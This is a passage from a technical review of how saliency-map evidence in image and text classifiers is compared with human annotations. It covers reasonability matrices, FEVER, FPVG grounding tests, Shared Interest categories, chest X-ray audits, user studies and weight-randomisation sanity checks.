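Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, use all four cells and call the table a reasonability matrix. Their model classified photographs of people as showing a man or a woman. An annotator looked at the heatmap for each photograph and answered two questions: whether the highlighted area contained the details needed to classify the person, and whether it contained unnecessary details. The evidence counted as reasonable only if the first answer was yes and the second was no.

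This rule needs no overlap score because the annotator judges the heatmap directly. The first question is more lenient than GTC, since a face may be enough to classify someone even if it is a small part of the person. The second question is similar to checking whether SC is high.

Gao and colleagues applied the rule to 750 validation photographs. The model answered 119 of them wrongly, the annotator judged the evidence unreasonable in 232, and 295 had at least one of these faults. So 56 photographs (119 + 232 − 295) had both faults, and the other 63 wrong answers came with evidence the annotator accepted. These 63 are more than half of the errors, and they belong in the cell that Teso and Kersting leave empty. In one example, the heatmap covered a man's beard, but the model's answer was still wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from having too few similar training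 examples, in which case the remedy would be more data rather than the removal of a shortcut.

They then retrained the model in several ways. The baseline learned only from the correct labels. The full method also used outlines that the annotator had drawn for the 295 faulty cases, and penalised the model when its heatmap differed from them. The strength of this penalty can vary by cell. For a right answer with unreasonable evidence, for instance, the heatmap can count for more than the answer, which needs no repair. On 750 new photographs the results were:

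| | Labels only | Labels and outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right, evidence reasonable | 306 | 518 |
| Answer right, evidence unreasonable | 310 | 104 |
| Answer wrong, evidence reasonable | 33 | 94 |
| Answer wrong, evidence unreasonable | 101 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 82.9% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but people rejected the evidence behind half of the baseline's correct answers, compared with a sixth of the retrained model's. However, the training rewarded good heatmaps directly, so it may have improved the heatmaps more than the model's use of evidence.

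The size of each cell also depends on how people judge the evidence. Annotators rated the baseline's evidence unreasonable for 31% of the validation photographs but 55% of the new ones. Some change is unsurprising, because the photographs were different and the baseline had received extra training. But one annotator judged the first set, and a majority vote of three decided the second. Those three also saw heatmaps from four models for every photograph, and a mediocre heatmap may look worse next to a good one. The comparison between the two columns is safer than either column alone, because the same people judged both in the same way.

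### Scores that give credit only for both

Counting only the top left cell reduces the table to a single number. For the two models above, this gives 40.8% and 69.1%.

An earlier and better-known score of this kind comes from *FEVER* (2018), a fact-checking task by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues. A system receives a claim, looks for relevant sentences in Wikipedia, and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or don't provide enough information. It gets credit for a "supported" or "refuted" label only if it also returns the right sentences. The best system in the original paper labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.9% when the evidence had to be right too, so more than a third of its correct labels lacked the required evidence. These results are from 2018 and don't show how well current systems check facts.

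FEVER needs no saliency method because the system outputs its evidence along with its answer. The gap between the two scores is still not a direct measure of shortcuts, because a system might find a good sentence that no annotator listed and get no credit for it.

A single score also doesn't show why a model lost credit. A model could score 30% because it is usually wrong or because it is usually right for the wrong reasons, and an auditor would need the full table to tell which.

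### Sorting by removing the evidence

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, avoid saliency methods in another way. Their test, FPVG, is for models that answer questions about images and receive each image as a list of detected objects. The dataset they used, GQA, comes with automatically generated annotations of which objects are relevant to most of its questions. The model answers each question three times:

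1. with all the objects, giving the answer $a_{\text{all}}$
2. with only the relevant objects, giving $a_{\text{rel}}$
3. with only the irrelevant objects, giving $a_{\text{irrel}}$

The answer is well grounded if

$$a_{\text{all}} = a_{\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{all}} \neq a_{\text{irrel}} .$$

The model must keep its answer when only the relevant objects remain and change it when they are removed. The second condition catches models that ignore the image, which would give the same answer all three times. Combining this test with whether the original answer was correct again gives four categories.

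The two conditions resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the ERASER benchmark, but FPVG removes or keeps the objects that the annotations list as relevant, instead of those that a saliency method highlighted. It therefore tests faithfulness and, if the annotations match what people would choose, plausibility. It also requires both conditions to hold for the same question, whereas averages can hide cases where only one holds. For one model, Reich and colleagues found many questions with good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, as one would expect if the model were ignoring the image. FPVG also tests whether the answer changes, while the ERASER measures use the probability of the original answer. An answer can change after a small fall in its probability or stay the same after a large one.

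Here are the results for five of the ten systems they tested, as shares of all questions:

| System | Right, well grounded | Right, badly grounded | Wrong, well grounded | Wrong, badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 15.4% | 43.8% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
| OSCAR+ | 20.4% | 49.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| MMN | 21.9% | 46.3% | 5.9% | 25.9% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 20.4% | 39.6% | 12.2% | 27.8% |
| VLR | 24.6% | 32.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% |

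OSCAR+, a transformer pretrained on large collections of images and text, was the most accurate, but 71% of its correct answers were badly grounded. VLR, which works through explicit symbolic steps, was much less accurate but better grounded, though 57% of its correct answers were still badly grounded. Badly grounded correct answers outnumbered well-grounded ones in all ten systems. These systems date from 2018 to 2022, so the shares are weak evidence about current models.

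They probably also overstate the problem. Suppose a model sees a red ball and correctly answers "yes" to "Is the ball red?". If the ball is removed, the model may still answer "yes" because that is the more common answer. FPVG would then classify the original answer as badly grounded, even though the model had used the ball. Failing the second condition shows only that the model didn't need the relevant object, not that it didn't use it. This could affect many cases, since the systems still answered 36% to 50% of questions correctly with only the irrelevant objects.

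Incomplete annotations cause a similar error. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a football player's jersey, where the picture shows several players but the annotation lists only one. Removing that player leaves others in the same jersey, and a model that sensibly looked at them would fail.

To check whether the categories reflect what the model used, Reich and colleagues removed objects one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal affected one model's answer. The ranking matched the relevant objects in 29.8% of well-grounded cases and 16.0% of badly grounded ones. Grad-CAM's rankings matched at similar rates in the two groups, 10.4% and 8.5%. The categories carry some information, but the label on any one answer is hard to trust because the match was low even in well-grounded cases.

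The more useful evidence is that badly grounded answers hold up worse when conditions change. Reich and colleagues trained several models on a dataset with two test sets, a familiar one and one where the answers that were common in training no longer help. They counted correct answers for every incorrect one:

| | Familiar test set | Changed test set |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, well grounded | 1.35 | 0.77 |
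| UpDn, badly grounded | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| VLR, well grounded | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| VLR, badly grounded | 1.09 | 1.05 |

For UpDn, an attention-based model, the ratio fell by 43% for well-grounded answers and by 61% for badly grounded ones, as expected if the badly grounded answers relied more on shortcuts. VLR's ratio hardly changed in either category, which Reich and colleagues attribute to the model being almost insensitive to which answers were common in training. Bad grounding therefore seems to be a warning about how a model will perform in new conditions, but how much it matters depends on what the model relies on instead.

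### The eight Shared Interest categories

Boggust and colleagues sort each decision by which of four patterns of overlap it shows between the model's evidence and the human annotation, and by whether the answer is right. This makes eight named categories. Labelling the evidence only as right or wrong would group highlights that cover just a dog's ear with highlights that cover the dog and the whole garden, though they suggest different problems.

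| Category | Answer | Overlap | Example | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | The highlights cover nearly all of a trailer truck | The model used the evidence that people marked |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High SC, low GTC | A tractor's tyre leads to "tractor" | The marks include more than the model needs, or the model relies on a detail that may be missing elsewhere |
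| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | A helmet leads to "snowmobile" | The model uses a shortcut, the context is useful, or the marks are incomplete |
| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low SC | A streetcar and its tracks lead to "streetcar" | The model uses helpful context, or will fail without it |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The highlights cover a moped, and the model answers "motor scooter" | The label is ambiguous or imprecise, or the model misread the right evidence |
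| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | Two dogs in a shopping cart lead to "whippet" | The model relies too much on a few details |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A church behind a moped leads to "church" | The model responded to something else in the picture |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | A field beside a trailer truck leads to "harvester" | The surroundings outweighed the right evidence |

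The categories help auditors decide what to look at next. An auditor looking for mislabelled examples can start with the confusers, and one looking for shortcuts can start with sufficient context. But the category alone doesn't show what, if anything, went wrong. For example, a dermatologist saw highlights extending beyond skin lesions and found them interesting rather than suspicious, because cancer can extend beyond the visible edge.

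The category names also imply more than the overlap can show. "Sufficient subset" implies that the highlighted part was enough for the model to reach its answer. That is fair for the beer reviews, where the cut-off rule tests the model on the highlighted words alone. The rules for photographs include no such test, so the model has not been shown the tyre without the rest of the tractor. Similarly, "context confusion" implies that the field caused the wrong answer, but establishing that would require removing the field and running the model again, as FPVG does with objects.

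The dataset labels the photograph "shopping cart", but the highlights cover the faces of the two whippets. SC is high, presumably because the rectangle around the cart also encloses the dogs. The category therefore means that the model used part of the evidence for a shopping cart, although it seems to have ignored the cart and recognised the dogs.

Calling that answer wrong is also doubtful, since the picture does contain whippets. The same goes for the church, which is in the background, and for the motor scooter, which is hard to distinguish from a moped. The model's answer is therefore at least defensible in three of the four photographs that illustrate the wrong answers. Boggust and colleagues point out that the dataset, ImageNet, gives a single label to pictures that contain several objects, so an auditor should check the labels before drawing strong conclusions from the lower half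 of the table.

### Where the definitions overlap

Taken literally, the definitions can put one decision into two categories, because IoU can never exceed the smaller of GTC and SC. A sufficient subset has low GTC, so its IoU is also low and it meets the definition of sufficient context as well. A context-dependent decision also meets that definition, because its low SC means its IoU is low. Among wrong answers, every insufficient subset and every case of context confusion also counts as a distractor for the same reason.

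*Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, which compares human annotations with the highlights of networks that diagnose drowning from CT scans, provides a real example. These are the median scores:

| Network | GTC | SC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| VGG16 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| InResV2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A correct decision with VGG16's scores would be better described as context dependent than as sufficient context, because the highlights cover 90% of the marked area. But its low IoU would make it sufficient context, which suggests that the network found its evidence outside the marks.

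One solution is to apply the rules in order. The auditor first checks for high IoU, then for the two patterns in which GTC and SC differ, and assigns low IoU only to the remaining decisions. Each decision then gets at most one category, but the low-IoU group still mixes partial overlap with none. For example, if GTC and SC are both 0.5, IoU is 0.33. Half of the highlights lie within the marks, yet the decision may be grouped with those whose highlights miss the marks entirely.

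There may also be decisions that fit nowhere. "High" and "low" need not meet, and a score between them is neither. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) adapts the same measures and makes room for the middle. It divides GTC and SC into separate intervals and names three combinations:

- overestimation, with high GTC and low SC
- underestimation, with low GTC and high SC
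- partial alignment, with medium values of both

No decision can belong to two of these groups. However, dividing each of the two measures into three intervals gives nine combinations, and the named groups cover only three of them. This is enough for picking out clear examples of each type, but not for sorting a whole dataset.

A simpler scheme leaves out IoU and uses one cut-off, $c$, for both of the other measures:

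| | SC at least $c$ | SC below $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| GTC at least $c$ | Human aligned, or confuser | Context dependent, or context confusion |
| GTC below $c$ | Sufficient or insufficient subset | Sufficient context, or distractor |

Every decision now has exactly one category, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Little is lost by leaving out IoU, because the other two measures determine it. If both are at least $c$, the formula from the previous section gives

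$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} \le \frac{2}{c} - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{IoU} \ge \frac{c}{2-c} .$$

A human-aligned decision has an IoU of at least 0.33 with a cut-off of 0.5, and at least 0.54 with a cut-off of 0.7.

### How the cut-offs move a decision

The category now depends on both the threshold chosen to turn importance numbers into highlights and the value of $c$ chosen to separate high scores from low ones.

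Take the 100-cell image again, with 40 marked cells, but suppose this time that one of the ten most important cells lies outside the marks. A strict threshold that keeps ten cells then gives an SC of 9/10 = 0.90, a GTC of 9/40 = 0.23 and an IoU of 9/41 = 0.22. The more lenient thresholds give the same scores as before. If the model's answer was correct, the simple scheme sorts the decision as follows:

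| Cells kept | GTC | SC | Category with $c = 0.5$ | Category with $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | Sufficient subset | Sufficient subset |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Human aligned | Sufficient subset |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Human aligned | Context dependent |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Context dependent | Context dependent |

With $c = 0.5$, the decision passes through three categories as the threshold loosens, but with $c = 0.7$ it is never human aligned. For a wrong answer, the same changes would turn an insufficient subset into a confuser and then into context confusion. An auditor might therefore attribute the error to the model relying on too few details, to a bad label, or to the background, depending only on the threshold.

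The size of the marked area can also affect the category. With the 80-cell rectangle from the previous section, highlighting 30 cells at random gives an expected SC of 0.80 and GTC of 0.30, which corresponds to a "sufficient subset". With ten marked cells and 60 highlighted at random, the expected SC is 0.10 and GTC is 0.60, which corresponds to "context dependent". The number of decisions in each category therefore needs to be compared with a null baseline, as an overlap score does.

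Coarse highlights have a similar effect. InResV2's highlights in the CT study covered all the human marks, but typically only 14% of the highlighted area lay within them. The label "context dependent" suggests that the network used the surrounding tissue, but the study describes the highlights as coarse-grained, so the saliency method may have been unable to mark a smaller area.

The choice of saliency method can even change whether a model's average result counts as aligned. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* compares highlights from several variants of LRP with the area of the lungs. In the pneumonia tasks, most variants had a mean IoU between 0.52 and 0.57 at the lower of two thresholds, while two others had 0.37 or less. If an IoU of 0.5 counts as high, the average result would count as aligned under most variants but not under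 those two.

The cut-off for "high" has no natural value either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people judged 81.6% of the retrained model's heatmaps reasonable, yet their mean IoU with the areas an annotator had marked was only 0.36. A cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected many heatmaps that people accepted.

Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one threshold rule, and this advice therefore applies to the categories too. They say that the values for "high" and "low" depend on both the method and the rule, and that analysts should choose them by looking at the distribution of scores. This helps an analyst find the clearest examples of each pattern in one dataset, but it makes models harder to compare. If "high" means the top quarter of each model's scores, a quarter of the decisions will have high IoU however good the model is. To compare two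 models, an auditor would have to choose the cut-offs on one and apply the same values to the other. Repeating the count with a few other cut-offs would also help, since a difference that appears at only one of them may come from the choice of cut-off rather than the models.

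## What have audits of real models found?

Boggust and colleagues designed their eight categories to help people judge a model, and they tried them out with one dermatologist looking at a melanoma classifier and one machine-learning researcher looking at a model that scores beer reviews. Larger audits, mostly of chest X-ray models, have since tested whether evidence that looks good goes with correct answers.

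### A dermatologist and a melanoma classifier

Boggust and colleagues trained the classifier to label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The images came from the ISIC 2016 challenge, which provides an outline of each lesion. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.822, which is the average of its accuracy on malignant lesions and its accuracy on benign ones. A model that labelled every lesion benign would get 0.5. The highlights were the five patches that LIME scored as most supportive of the prediction.

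The dermatologist spent 30 minutes looking at examples from each category and suggesting what to examine next, while the researchers asked open-ended questions. The dermatologist's first impression of the human-aligned cases was good, but the sufficient subsets caused some concern because the model seemed to ignore parts of a lesion that showed meaningful signs of cancer.

The sufficient context and distractor cases were the most serious problem. Their highlights covered skin far from the lesion, or artefacts in the photograph. The artefacts appeared only in benign images, so a model could use them to answer "benign" correctly in this dataset and then miss a melanoma with an artefact beside it. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" because there were too many such cases, though a few would have been tolerable.

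That verdict seems sensible, and the dermatologist would not have reached it from a score of 0.822 alone. It is less clear whether the categories were needed. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone looking at random images might have missed the pattern or not realised how common it was, but no second dermatologist looked at random images for comparison. If the artefacts affected a fifth of the images, a random sample of 20 would contain about four.

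The number of bad cases also depends partly on the fixed cut-off, since five patches may cover much more than a small lesion. Covering the artefacts and running the classifier again would have tested more directly whether it used them.

### A researcher and the beer reviews

The researcher, an author of the saliency method Sufficient Input Subsets, used the categories in a 45-minute session to re-examine a model and dataset from the method's original evaluation. The model predicted how highly a reviewer had rated a beer's appearance, and human annotators had marked the sentences about appearance.

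Most reviews had high SC, which the researcher found reassuring about the saliency method. But high SC reflects well on the method only if the model really used the marked sentences, which was in doubt. The sufficient subsets showed that some correct predictions rested on the single word "beautiful", which the researcher thought too general to distinguish a beer's appearance from its other aspects. Relying on such general praise was more worrying when the prediction was wrong.

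The researcher also found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations, which nobody had noticed in the original analysis. That analysis, done by skimming a large unsorted file, had already shown that the model linked general praise to high scores, but particular words like "beautiful" had taken longer to notice.

The faulty annotations are the firmest result of the two sessions, since anyone can check them by reading the reviews. Otherwise, the sessions show very little, because they had only two participants and no control condition. The researcher compared the categories with their memory of earlier work, and a second look at familiar data may reveal new things with any tool. The designers of the categories also ran both sessions. The sessions show that people can find real flaws this way, but not how often they would do so or how often they would reject a sound model.

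### How well do highlights find disease on chest X-rays?

Chest X-rays suit larger audits because radiologists have marked the location of disease in several public datasets. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022), the standard reference, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the ground truth, and three others outlined the findings independently. The second group's scores set a realistic target for the saliency methods, since even experts don't draw identical outlines.

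Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them did worse than the radiologists. In the preprint, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was on average 24.0% below the radiologists', and its pointing-game score was 29.4% below. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and the highlights did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. But Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings.

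For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUROC of 0.969, meaning that when an X-ray with a device was paired with one without, the model scored the first higher about 97% of the time. Yet the highest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The model may have relied on something else that tends to accompany devices, or Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse to locate a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the model or the saliency method causes poor localization scores.

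Newer models have similar weaknesses. *XBench* (2025) tested seven vision-language models on 12,601 cases covering 36 findings. Training on medical images helped the models locate large, well-defined abnormalities, but they still did badly on small lesions and diffuse disease.

### The VinDr-CXR audit

To find out whether good overlap is a sign of a correct answer, an auditor has to score overlap on wrong answers as well as correct ones, as Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) did in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* They used VinDr-CXR, a public dataset in which several radiologists independently drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding, and kept only the boxes on which at least two of three readers agreed. They used Integrated Gradients to make 1,528 heatmaps for two convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXtV2-Tiny) and one transformer (Swin-B).

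Even when the models were right, little of the importance lay in the boxes. The highest precision-mass was 0.153, which would put about 85% of the importance outside the boxes if this measure is the same as mass accuracy, as it appears to be. Whether that score is better than chance depends on the size of the boxes. It would be three times the chance score if the boxes covered 5% of an image, but about equal to chance if they covered 15%.

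Some developers report far higher agreement. For the pneumonia classifier *HybridCATNet*, the mean IoU between Grad-CAM's highlights and the areas radiologists marked was 0.812. That figure isn't comparable with 0.153 because the saliency method and the measure were different, and because pneumonia can fill much of a lung while a nodule may be tiny.

The more important result concerns false alarms in which the model named the wrong disease on an X-ray that did contain an abnormality. In these cases, the highlights fell on the real abnormality more than chance would predict, by a pooled 9.8% (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). A reviewer who saw a heatmap over diseased tissue might take it as support for the wrong diagnosis. However, the chance score came from a formula. If the formula assumes that importance is spread evenly over the image, any highlights that favour the lungs over the borders would beat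 it, and the result would be weaker evidence that the highlights track disease.

Zain and colleagues also divided the findings that the models missed into two groups. In an attentive miss, the highlights fell on the marked abnormality, such as a nodule, but the model didn't report it. This suggests that the model detected something but gave it too little weight or the wrong name. In a blind miss, the highlights were elsewhere, such as on the shoulder, which suggests that the model never detected the abnormality.

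For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). An enlarged heart takes up a large area near the middle of the picture, so highlights could easily overlap it by chance. The highlights also may not explain the missed finding, because Zain and colleagues used the label that the model ranked first, which may well be a different disease. An attentive miss could then mean that the model treated the region as evidence for that other disease.

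They conclude that overlap with the boxes should not count as evidence that a diagnosis is correct, and they offer the audit as a source of warnings to complement ordinary error analysis. The results come from a single dataset with coarse boxes, and the choice of label excluded three important findings, including collapsed lungs. DenseNet-121 also narrowly failed a check of whether the highlights change when a model's weights are scrambled, so its heatmaps are less trustworthy than the other two models'.

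### Can highlights flag a model's errors?

A hospital using a model has no human-drawn boxes to compare with the model's heatmaps, but it could check whether the heatmaps highlight a sensible part of the body. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether this check helps identify wrong answers. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then examined 303,768 decisions per model on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi (the VinDr-CXR test set).

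For each heatmap, they divided the share of importance inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the importance, this "enrichment" is 1.6. They compared enrichment with a simpler signal, the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the chance that a correct report from DenseNet-121 scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the result of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and had been tuned on NIH data.

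| X-rays from | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was useless in the first two places. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, reports whose heatmaps were concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such reports were less likely to be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the difference comes from which diseases the model reported at each place and how often it was wrong about each.

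In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings DenseNet-121 reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%.

Enrichment is a lenient test, because a false alarm about a healthy patch of lung passes it easily. Measuring overlap with the disease itself might work better, and the same study provides slight evidence for this. On the Stanford X-rays, DenseNet-121's highest point lay within the radiologists' outline for 68.7% of the findings it correctly reported, but only 54.1% of all outlined findings. The transformer showed the reverse pattern, at 15.1% and 36.8%. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports and got some wrong, so some of the apparent false alarms on the NIH X-rays were probably real findings.

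DenseNet-121's heatmap importance was more concentrated on the chest when it missed a finding than when it correctly reported nothing, which fits the idea of an attentive miss. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these misses as cases where the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. Most of them can be identified from the model's confidence, without a heatmap.

### Right regions with wrong labels

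All these audits rely on a saliency method, so a misplaced highlight may come from the method rather than the model. Segmentation models avoid part of this problem because they label every pixel and so output a region directly. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) uses them to show that a model can outline an object correctly and still label it based on the background.

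They trained models to outline birds and label them as landbirds or waterbirds, with each bird pasted onto a land or water background. In one version of the training data, type and background were unrelated. In the other, 95% of the birds had the matching background. The test images always contained equal numbers of all four combinations. Achara and colleagues then looked at the pixels that really belonged to a bird and measured the share that had "flipped":

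$$\text{Flip} = \frac{\text{bird pixels given the label of the other bird type}}{\text{all bird pixels}} .$$

The remaining bird pixels are either correct or missed, meaning that the model labelled them as background. These are the results for a standard convolutional model:

| Share of bird pixels | Background unrelated in training | Background matched 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.6% | 83.4% |
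| Flipped to the other bird | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Missed | 2.6% | 4.0% |

About five-sixths of the additional errors were flips. The models still found most of each bird but more often gave it the wrong label. The same happened with real photographs of cats and dogs, where a model trained mostly on outdoor dogs could outline an indoor dog but label it a cat. Two training methods meant to reduce reliance on the background left 11.7% of the bird pixels flipped.

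However, an outline is an output and doesn't show which pixels determined the label. The errors reveal the background's influence only because the test set includes waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For a waterbird over water, a model using the same shortcut would outline the right region and give the right label, and an auditor who took the outline as the model's evidence would find nothing wrong. These experiments involve only two types of object and a deliberately planted shortcut, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is in practice.

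Achara and colleagues also found that the flips were concentrated in images where the model's uncertainty between the two labels was high. This uncertainty can be calculated without human marks. As with the X-rays, the model's confidence was useful for predicting errors.

### Do highlights help people understand a model?

Even if highlights can't flag individual errors, an audit may be worth doing if they help people learn how a model behaves. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied a model's answers to five images, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. While studying, some saw highlights, some saw none, and a control group saw highlights that a program had computed from the image without using the model. Nobody saw highlights while making predictions.

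There were three tasks. One repeated the husky and wolf experiment with a model biased towards the background. The second used two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. These are the average shares of the model's answers that people predicted correctly over the three rounds:

| Highlights seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
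|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, which supports the original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. That experiment lacked a comparison group, which this study added. Plain gradients made no clear difference with the huskies but helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

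Colin and colleagues then checked whether an automatic faithfulness score could have predicted these results. They used a deletion test similar to comprehensiveness in the ERASER benchmark. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The negative trend is weak evidence because it comes from only six saliency methods and three tasks, but developers can't assume that a better deletion score means a more useful heatmap.

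Their explanation for the foxes is that highlights show where to look but not what matters there. If the highlights cover a fox's ears, a person still doesn't know whether the model is responding to their shape, size or fur colour. Snow behind a husky can be recognised without that kind of interpretation. The highlighted regions of the two classes also looked most alike in the fox task, which supports this explanation, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, highlights are best at exposing shortcuts that are easy to recognise, like snow or a metal token, and worst at exposing subtle ones.

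The methods in that study also differed in appearance, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating both the data and the classifier. They showed 200 people graphs of values over time, each with a highlighted region that overlapped the part the classifier actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answers in 20 more rounds.

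Participants made worse predictions at 70% faithfulness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements in faithfulness may therefore make little difference to users. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using. Every group saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether they were more useful than no highlights.

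Participants' own ratings tracked their performance only in the group with perfect highlights, and users of a real model can't know whether its highlights are perfect. This weakens studies that measure only opinions. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the model. Their answers show which heatmaps people like, but that may have little to do with what people learn from them.

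Highlights may also help professionals do their job without helping anyone judge the model. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Because the heatmaps always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the same scans again. The heatmap's highest point was inside the marked lesion 91% of the time, so the heatmaps could help simply by pointing to the tumour. Testing whether heatmaps help radiologists catch the model's mistakes would require many scans where the model is wrong and the heatmap looks convincing.

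## Do the highlights show what the model used?

When a heatmap on a chest X-ray missed the disease, the audits could not show whether the error came from the model or the saliency method. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by testing saliency methods on models they understand better than usual, because they erased what the models had learned, planted flaws in them or built them by hand.

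### Scrambling the model's weights

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, so replacing them with random numbers erases what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this should also change the highlights. They randomized the layer nearest the output, compared the new heatmap with the original, and continued layer by layer down to the input. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

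The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the importance numbers changed almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible after much more scrambling. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on black, with a black baseline, every background pixel gets an importance of zero whatever the weights are. The highlights of an untrained network would therefore lie entirely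 on the digit, and their saliency coverage (SC) against an outline of the digit would be a perfect 1.0.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. An auditor could easily mistake the resulting heatmap for a sensible explanation.

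A saliency method that fails these tests can't help find shortcuts, because a shortcut is something the network has learned. Passing shows much less, because even a map of random numbers generated from the weights would pass. It would change completely whenever the weights did, but reveal nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nonetheless takes low similarity after scrambling as a sign that its highlights are what the model sees.

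The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Good highlights should fall on the shape for the first model and on the digit for the second. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so Guided Backpropagation's failure on the original does not show that its highlights are always independent of the model.

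### Models built to rely on a known artefact

A more practical test is whether highlights can expose a shortcut. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three artefacts in training images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each artefact appeared with only one label. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

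To confirm that a model relied on an artefact, researchers added the artefact to images that the model had assigned to other labels and measured how often the answer switched to the artefact's label. They classed a model as reliant if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact and label.

They then compared three kinds of explanation:

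- Highlights from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a label's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist".
- A ranking of the training images that most influenced the model's performance on a given test image.

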